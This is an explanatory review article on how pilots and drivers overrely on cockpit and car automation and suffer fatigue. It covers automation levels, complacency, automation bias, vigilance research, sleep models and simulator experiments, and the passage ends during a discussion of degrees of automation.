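# Overreliance on Automation and Fatigue Among Pilots and Drivers

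## Basic concepts: automation levels, overreliance and fatigue

Airliners, and a growing number of cars, can control their own speed and direction for long stretches while a person watches. In most of these vehicles, if the automation fails or meets a situation its designers did not plan for, the pilot or driver has to notice and take control, sometimes within seconds. Failures are rare, so the person watching nearly always finds nothing wrong. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, for reasons psychologists still debate, and they are worse at it when tired.

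Overreliance and fatigue can reinforce each other. A tired person has more reason to rely on automation, and supervising it for hours can make even a rested person drowsy. But the British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, lists reduced driver fatigue as a possible benefit of assisted driving, and overreliance and reduced vigilance as possible new dangers. Vigilance means staying alert for a rare signal. Researchers call its decline over a long watch the vigilance decrement.

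### The airliner cockpit

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. An autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed or thrust. The flight management system is the computer that guides both. The crew enter the route, weights and altitude limits, and it calculates the horizontal and vertical path for the autopilot to follow.

Each system has several modes, which determine what it controls and how. In one climb mode, the engines stay at a set thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In another, the autothrottle holds the speed. The flight mode annunciator, a small display, shows which modes are active. Some mode changes happen without any action by the crew, and a crew that loses track of the mode can rely on a protection it does not have. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *FAA's AC great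 advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface* recounts the approach of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 to San Francisco in July 2013, when the pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed. It was not doing so, and the Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of the runway.

Airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, describes how two pilots divide the work in its guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022). At any moment one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring". The pilot flying is responsible for controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off, and should hand over control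 before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft and the instructions from air traffic control, calls out any deviation and steps in if the call has no effect. For example, if the aircraft is too high on its approach, the pilot monitoring calls out the error, and the pilot flying should acknowledge it and correct the path. After two calls without a response, the pilot monitoring takes control and breaks off the landing.

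The industry used to call this second person the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA pressed for the newer term because "it makes better sense to characterize pilots by what they are doing". The change made monitoring a job in its own right. The FAA advises pilots to watch the instruments as closely as in manual flight and to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is engaged.

Some airlines describe cockpit automation in levels. The FAA discourages using these levels rigidly, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other aids on and off in many combinations that don't fit a simple ordered scale. Regulators and manufacturers do use such a scale for cars.

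### Levels of driving automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver | Adaptive cruise control |
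| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, throughout | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives within set conditions | The car, but the driver must take over when asked | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4, high automation | Drives within set conditions, with no human fallback | The car | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5, full automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The car | None on sale |

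The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road safety regulator, describes the person's role up to Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". A public version of the SAE chart from PAVE (2026), a public education campaign about automated vehicles, states that this applies even when the person's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At Level 3, the person may look away but must remain available for a takeover, the return of control from the automation to the person.

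Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, shows why drivers must keep watching the road when using partial automation. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, it allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert if the driver looks away for five continuous seconds. Above 65 mph, however, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still react to a stopped car, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect the current generation to do so reliably at high speed and at night.

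Level 3 has had a short commercial life so far. German regulators approved Mercedes' Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos while it was on, and Mercedes took responsibility for crashes. It worked only under narrow conditions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), lists a top speed of 64 km/h, congested highways, daylight, good weather and detailed map coverage. Mercedes left the system out of the new S-Class in January 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has dropped its own version from the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand. The German trade press, for example Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, treats both departures as provisional.

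China is cautiously moving in the opposite direction. Its government has conditionally approved a Changan saloon for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox for up to 80 km/h on specified expressways in Beijing, according to China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*. TechInsights' analysts' note *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) classes these as tightly regulated trials, not commercial launches. Because so few Level 3 cars are privately owned, research on takeovers has to rely heavily on simulators and test tracks.

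Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the system cannot continue, it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. This removes the problem of the inattentive driver, but the service is limited to areas and conditions the company has prepared for.

A car with a higher automation level is not necessarily more capable. According to 凤凰网, the system that replaced Drive Pilot changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights for a whole journey. It is still Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout, whereas Drive Pilot was Level 3 although it could do little more than follow a queue. The Department for Transport warns that marketing labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" confuse people about their own responsibilities. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE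 scale and found a gap between the clarity it provides and what those groups understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to write.

SAE International defines each automation level by the role the designers expect the person to play, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. Overreliance appears as a difference between the expected role and the person's actual behaviour.

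### Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

Overreliance means using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations it was not designed for. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a Texas interstate, killing the Honda's driver. According to the Ford's data, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and had relied too much on the automation.

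Complacency is a narrower idea, and people use the term loosely. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' confidential incident reports, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review for the American research organisation MITRE). Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so a more testable definition is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. If a fuel system occasionally develops an imbalance that takes fifteen minutes to become dangerous, a pilot who checks every ten minutes will catch it in time. One who checks once an hour, because the system has worked well for years, is complacent even on flights where nothing goes wrong. A pilot who checks at a sensible rate can still miss a failure that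 develops in seconds, without being complacent. It is disputed whether complacency explains missed failures or merely relabels them.

Automation bias means basing a decision on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. A driver shows this bias by changing lanes because the blind-spot lamp is dark, without glancing over a shoulder. A pilot shows it by shutting down an engine because of a fire warning while every other engine instrument reads normal. Either of them may have been wide awake and watching closely, which distinguishes automation bias from complacency.

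Trust calibration, or how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do, underlies all of these concepts. People can trust a system too little or too much, and experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron summarises found signs of both. Students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of them used it under normal conditions, rising to 50% under high workload, and the share did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

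Psychologists have also used a 20-item questionnaire to try to measure how prone a person is to complacency. Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Students with high scores monitored worse. But the scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so it is hard to tell how much the scale measures attitudes to machines and how much it measures general absent-mindedness.

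Missing a failure does not prove overreliance. Jones and Endsley, whose analysis of 143 aviation incidents Gawron also reviews, found that pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Distraction and overreliance can occur together, as the NTSB concluded they did in Texas, but investigators usually infer the link between them.

### Fatigue and workload

Sleep-related fatigue is impairment caused by too little sleep, too many hours awake, or working at the body clock's low point, which for most people falls in the hours before dawn. Limits on duty time target this kind of fatigue, and sleep is the only real cure. Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness caused by long periods of monitoring with little to do, and it can affect someone who slept well. A change of task may relieve it quickly.

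Either can end in a microsleep, an unintended sleep lasting seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 120 metres during a four-second microsleep. People are also groggy and perform poorly in the minutes after waking. This is called sleep inertia, and it matters whenever a resting pilot might have to take the controls in a hurry.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person at a given moment, and it is different from fatigue. At four in the morning, six hours into an ocean crossing, the autopilot is flying and the radio is quiet. The crew's workload is close to its lowest of the night, but they may be struggling to stay awake. A rested crew landing in a thunderstorm has a high workload but little fatigue. Automation that reduces workload therefore doesn't make up for lost sleep, and it may add passive fatigue. The Department for Transport found mixed evidence on workload among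 drivers using partial automation.

### Measures and kinds of evidence

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single question on which people rate how sleepy they have just been, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). A rating of 7 means they are sleepy but can stay awake without effort. Answering takes seconds, so researchers can repeat the question through a flight or a drive. However, tired people are not always good judges of how impaired they are, and being asked can wake them up a little.

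The psychomotor vigilance test measures performance instead. In the standard ten-minute version, a person watches a display and presses a button each time a signal appears, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. Rested people usually respond in about a quarter of a second. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse, and lapses become more frequent with sleep loss. Nobody can take the test while flying or driving, so it has to be given before or after.

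PERCLOS is the share of time, often over one minute, in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil, excluding ordinary blinks. Nine seconds of slow closure in a minute gives 15%. A camera can record it during work without interrupting anyone, but sunglasses and poor light interfere with the measurement, and a person can be inattentive with open eyes. A driver-facing camera also does not necessarily measure PERCLOS. According to the NTSB, the driver monitoring system in the Mach-E was built to detect distraction, not drowsiness.

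For workload, the usual instrument is NASA-TLX, the space agency's Task Load Index. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times each item wins becomes its weight $w_i$, and with ratings $r_i$ the score is

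$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average. With either method, a single score given after the task can hide a short peak in demand during a long quiet period, and a low score does not mean that the person was alert. Tasks with little to do don't always score low, since people often rate a long, uneventful watch as hard mental work.

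The evidence on overreliance and fatigue comes from several kinds of sources, each with limits. Theories suggest what to study, but several can explain the same lapse. Experiments can isolate a cause, though participants know that no lives are at risk and see failures far more often than they would at work. Surveys reach many working pilots and drivers but depend on accurate memory and honest answers, while sleep studies measure sleep directly in smaller groups of volunteers. Trials of cockpit AI test a particular tool with pilots, usually only a few of them and for a short time. Cameras in cars on public roads record ordinary behaviour, but drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which makes comparisons less reliable. Crash statistics count the outcome of most concern, but the NTSB considers the records probably incomplete for partial automation. Accident investigations reconstruct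 one event in great detail but cannot show how often the same lapse ended without harm.

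## Theories of why people monitor reliable automation badly

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical manufacturing, with a few examples from the flight deck, but her argument applies to any machine that a person has to supervise. In her account, designers who regard operators as inefficient and unreliable automate as much of the job as possible. This leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. The two main tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

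Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target. Novices overcorrect, and the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires more skill than normal control, because people do it when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed.

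Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills operators had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Operators must also know what the system is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Those who ran a plant manually would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation in a few seconds can act only on what they see at a glance.

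Bainbridge thought monitoring automation was close to impossible. Companies install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more information into account. A person therefore can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If fuel drains unevenly and one wing grows heavier, for example, the autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more correction, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can't correct any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

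The last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators who rarely have to step in get much less practice at thinking about the process than those who deal with alarms every day. Bainbridge also found it odd to train people to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that procedures lack. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) illustrates this point with the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' training pushed the nose down and the crews had to improvise. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this ability to improvise keeps complex systems working, though training and procedures tend to suppress it.

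Bainbridge's argument is plausible at each step, but she did not test it, and her paper has no figures for how quickly skills fade or how much awareness operators lose while monitoring. Experimenters have since tried to measure both.

### The vigilance decrement

Bainbridge's view of monitoring drew on older research. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined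 more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. According to Noyes's history of this research, shorter spells, breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

Later experimenters found the same decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Bainbridge made the stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A fall of 10% is much smaller than that claim implies, and Mackworth's observers still detected most of the double steps.

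For automation, the rarity of failures may matter more than how long a person monitors the system. People miss more signals, and respond to them more slowly, when the signals are rare or come at irregular times. The failures of a good autopilot are both rare and irregular. People who train with frequent signals do better later, even after the signals become rare. This supports giving pilots many simulated failures in training, though the studies used simple laboratory signals.

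A person can miss a signal for two different reasons, and signal detection theory separates them. They may be unable to tell it from the background, or they may see something but not feel sure enough to report it. Let $H$ be the share of signals a person reports and $F$ the share of non-signals they report by mistake, and let $z$ convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then their sensitivity is

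$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80% of signals, with false alarms on 10% of non-signals. This gives $d' = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12$. An hour later, the observer reports 70% of signals, with false alarms on 5.5% of non-signals, and $d'$ is still $0.52 + 1.60 = 2.12$. The observer can distinguish signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to respond.

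*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies have found this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are. True losses of sensitivity seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. If so, much of the vigilance decrement is a reasonable adjustment to rare signals, and telling people to try harder is unlikely to remove it.

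It is less clear whether monitoring goes wrong because it is exhausting or because it is dull. People do worse when irrelevant background events come faster, which suggests that watching uses up attention. But Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although the observers missed signals throughout. Jerison used only three displays and found a decline that began with the first signal. Making the task more complex can apparently either eliminate the decline or worsen it.

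### Misuse, disuse and trust

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had to watch the clock, pilots and drivers can often choose whether to use automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) describe two ways this choice can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for the people who will have to use the result. Abuse creates the leftover job that Bainbridge described, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that it encourages both misuse and disuse.

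Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous condition arises on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of these cases but also goes off on 1% of safe flights. Over 10,000 flights, it will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so a crew that ignores the alarm will be correct about 99% of the times it sounds. If designers make an alarm sensitive without considering how rare the condition is, they train crews to ignore it. This complicates Bainbridge's own answer to the vigilance problem, which was to have automatic alarms do the monitoring.

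Trust partly explains why people misuse some systems and neglect others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to set it up, and an exhausted driver may leave the steering to a system they trust very little. Heavy reliance therefore does not by itself show that someone trusts a system too much.

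Trusting a system more than its capability warrants tends to lead to misuse, and trusting it less tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See also consider the resolution of trust, which is how far it changes when the system's capability changes, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The Texas Mach-E crash shows why specificity matters. A driver who trusted the car's cruise control in general, after seeing it follow moving traffic, could be about right on average and still be badly wrong about how it would handle a stopped car.

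Ordinary experience may never correct this mistake. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it for). Thousands of miles behind moving traffic give a driver plenty of evidence of performance, but none about stopped cars. To learn about stopped cars safely, the driver needs to know something about process, in this case how the car treats objects its sensors have never detected moving.

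### Sleep pressure, the body clock and underload

All of these problems can affect someone who is wide awake. The standard theory of sleep-related fatigue is the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. In this model, sleepiness depends on two processes. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and the body clock raises and lowers alertness over roughly 24 hours whether or not the person has slept.

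In a common mathematical version, sleep pressure $S$ runs from 0 to 1. If it starts at $S_0$, then after $t$ hours it is

$$S_{\text{awake}} = 1-(1-S_0)\,e^{-t/18.2} \qquad S_{\text{asleep}} = S_0\,e^{-t/4.2}$$

Researchers estimated the two constants from recordings of brain activity during sleep. In this model, a person who sleeps from 11 pm to 7 am every night has an $S$ of about 0.09 on waking and about 0.62 at bedtime. If the same person is flying at 4 am after 21 hours awake, $S$ has reached 0.71 and the body clock is near its low point. A 40-minute nap would lower $S$ to about 0.61 but would not shift the clock.

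Neither equation has a term for the task, so an autopilot can reduce this kind of fatigue only by giving the pilot time to nap. But the task can mask sleepiness for a while, as when a busy approach keeps a tired pilot alert.

The underload account is meant to explain why even a rested person can become drowsy. When a task demands almost nothing, people put less effort into it, their alertness drops and their thoughts wander. The psychologists Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock called the result passive fatigue, to distinguish it from the active fatigue that follows long periods of demanding work. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, also propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to match low demand. If they are right, a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour has less attention available in an emergency, however hard they try.

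If people perform best at a middling level of demand and worse on either side of it, automation should help when demand is high and do harm when it is low. For illustration, suppose the best level is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and automation removes 30 points of demand. During a hectic approach at 90, demand drops to 60 and the pilot performs better. During a quiet cruise at 35, it drops to 5 and the pilot gets sleepier. If performance falls off equally on both sides of 50, automation helps only when demand starts above 65. At 60, it would do harm even though the pilot is slightly overloaded without it. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association, recommends using automation to prevent overload but not so much of it that the user gets bored.

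The prediction is hard to test strictly because nobody can say in advance which level of demand is best for a given person and task, so a curve of this shape can fit almost any result afterwards. Automation also doesn't always reduce demand. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

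### How better automation can raise the risk

If people miss more failures as failures become rarer, a more reliable system is not automatically a safer one. What counts is the number of failures that nobody catches:

$$\text{unrescued failures} = \text{failures} \times \text{chance that the human misses one}$$

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| How often the automation fails | Failures per million hours | Share the human misses | Unrescued failures per million hours |
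|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Once per 5,000 hours | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Once per 100,000 hours | 10 | 60% | 6 |

If automation fails once per 5,000 hours instead of once per 1,000, failures are five times rarer. But the human now misses 50% of them instead of 5%, so the risk of a missed failure doubles. At one failure per 100,000 hours, failures are another twenty times rarer and the share missed rises only to 60%, so the risk falls steeply.

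Better automation can therefore first raise the total risk and then lower it. The initial rise isn't inevitable. If people missed only 20% of the failures at a rate of one per 5,000 hours, there would be 40 unrescued failures, fewer than the original 50. The later fall is certain if reliability keeps improving, because people can't miss more failures than occur. Automation that fails less than once in 20,000 hours produces fewer than 50 failures per million hours, so it leaves fewer unrescued failures than the least reliable system in the table even if the person supervising it misses them all.

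The calculation treats all failures as equally serious and leaves out the human errors that automation prevents. It also assumes that people use every system in the same conditions, although drivers may use a system they trust on harder roads. It can't show where today's cars and aircraft lie on the curve, because that depends on how often people miss failures in practice.

Skipping a dangerous middle stage is one way to deal with it, but most researchers have instead tried to help people supervise automation, a job Bainbridge considered impossible. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the recommendations in influential research on human supervision of automation, from driving and other fields. Fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role. Around half recommended reducing the time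 or range of automated operation, and a similar share recommended training or conditioning people to supervise better. The most common recommendations, found in roughly 70% of studies or more, were designs that support the supervisor's thinking or draw on information from the surroundings.

### The dispute over complacency

Complacency is a common explanation when a pilot or driver misses a failure. If complacency means checking a system less often than its failure rate warrants, then calling someone complacent requires knowing how often they should have checked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a very reliable system may need to be checked only rarely.

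A simple inspection model shows why. Suppose that each check costs $c$ in attention taken from other work, that failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that each hour a failure goes unnoticed costs $k$. A person who checks every $T$ hours will notice a failure after $T/2$ hours on average. The total cost per hour, and the interval that minimises it, are

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda k T}{2} \qquad\qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

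If the failure rate falls to a hundredth of what it was, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Someone who should have checked every six minutes should now check once an hour, and may miss a failure that does its damage in the meantime. Calling this person complacent is, in Moray and Inagaki's words, "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). They thought the fault might lie in the design of the system.

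Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency. They argue that it replaces one label with another. An investigator concludes that a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the failure, and no observation could prove the explanation wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer their states of mind. They also complain that people apply such terms to situations the terms were never meant to cover. According to Aerossurance, for instance, British rail investigators classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined, although the danger was passing trains and the workers were not supervising automation.

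In a 2023 review of research on driving automation, Chu and Liu note that accident investigators and courts already use complacency to blame and punish drivers, and conclude that the research cannot support using it this way. Researchers have not settled whether complacency is a problem of the individual or of the whole system, and they have no valid measure specific to it. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory experiments, which can't show what happens over months or years of use. Chu and Liu want other researchers to use the term as little as possible.

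The complacency questionnaire shows how hard complacency is to measure, because a high score is poor evidence that someone will monitor badly. Prinzel and colleagues found that students with high scores monitored worse. But in an earlier experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See describe, high scorers caught 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

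Researchers can defend the concept of complacency without treating it as a character flaw. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains it through attention. In their model, complacency and automation bias overlap, and both arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, a claim that experiments could refute.

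Defenders can also point to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), which describes a computer simulation of human performance built from simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect and how it changes with task complexity, with variations in the automation's reliability, and when the automation hands control back from time to time. This does more than relabel the effect, although the simulation matches findings that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

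Researchers can sometimes address Moray and Inagaki's objection by calculating how often a person should check the automation. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* did this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, yet the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse under the model. Sensible adaptation to rare failures does not seem to explain the difference in that experiment, though the result depends on the penalties built into the model.

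These replies are stronger for laboratory research than for accident reports. An experimenter sets the failure rate and can record how often each person checks, while an accident investigator has one missed failure to explain and often no record of how the person had been monitoring before it. Without that record and some standard to compare it with, a finding of complacency is largely a guess about the person's state of mind.

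## Laboratory and flight simulator experiments on pilots

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign participants to different versions of the automation. If one group then misses more failures than another, that is good evidence that the automation caused the difference. Most of this research used students at desktop computers, but a few experiments put airline pilots in full flight simulators.

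### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's miss rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

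After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varying. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people could watch for them for half an hour. They missed failures when they had other work to do, which supports the view that complacency depends on competition for attention.

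The result also fits poorly with the argument that people check reliable machines less because checking them is rarely worthwhile. Some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor, so they had good reason to keep checking it. Consistency seems to matter as well as reliability.

### Automation bias and the second crew member

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid.

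In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would miss the same problems without an aid. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for six.

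| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce an event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other averages. Students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

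The aid improved the students' overall performance but made its mistakes much harder to catch. Compared with working without it, students were about 13 percentage points more likely to respond correctly when the aid was right and about 52 points less likely when it was wrong. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than about 80% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a cockpit one needless engine shutdown could outweigh many slightly late radio calls.

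The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But the students answered these questions after the session, so their answers may have been attempts to explain their own behaviour.

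Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots of computerised cockpits flight scenarios in which they could make both kinds. In the best-known example, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system gave a false fire warning, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine.

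Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain such errors better than blind faith. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has detected something they missed. The pilots may also have acted out of caution, since ignoring a real fire is usually worse than shutting down a healthy engine, but caution does not explain why they acted before checking the other indicators.

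In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would reduce these errors, with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either type of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference either, nor did telling students beforehand that they had to check the instructions. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

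The student pairs differed from airline crews in ways that weaken the result. Only one student in each pair could press the buttons, and the other had to work through 75 multiplication problems while helping to monitor. In an airline crew, the pilot monitoring has years of training and set procedures for challenging a colleague. The experiment was also so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs, such as half an error fewer per crew. In a parallel study of professional pilots, NASA found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

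### More automation, worse recovery

Automated aids differ in how much of a job they do. If fuel starts to leak, an aid might display the tank readings, diagnose the leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested whether more automation helps in normal operation but makes failures worse, by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They called this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

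The experiments measured very different things, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation between rankings. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation goes with a higher score, and $D$ is the number in which it goes with a lower one. If an experiment has three degrees of automation and performance after a failure gets worse at each step, all three pairs count towards $D$ and $\tau$ is −1.

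| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation's benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. The fall in workload was not statistically reliable, and two experiments found a strong increase instead. The loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) only just passed a lenient statistical test. It also partly overlaps with the result for performance when automation fails, because the researchers counted some missed failures as evidence of lost awareness.

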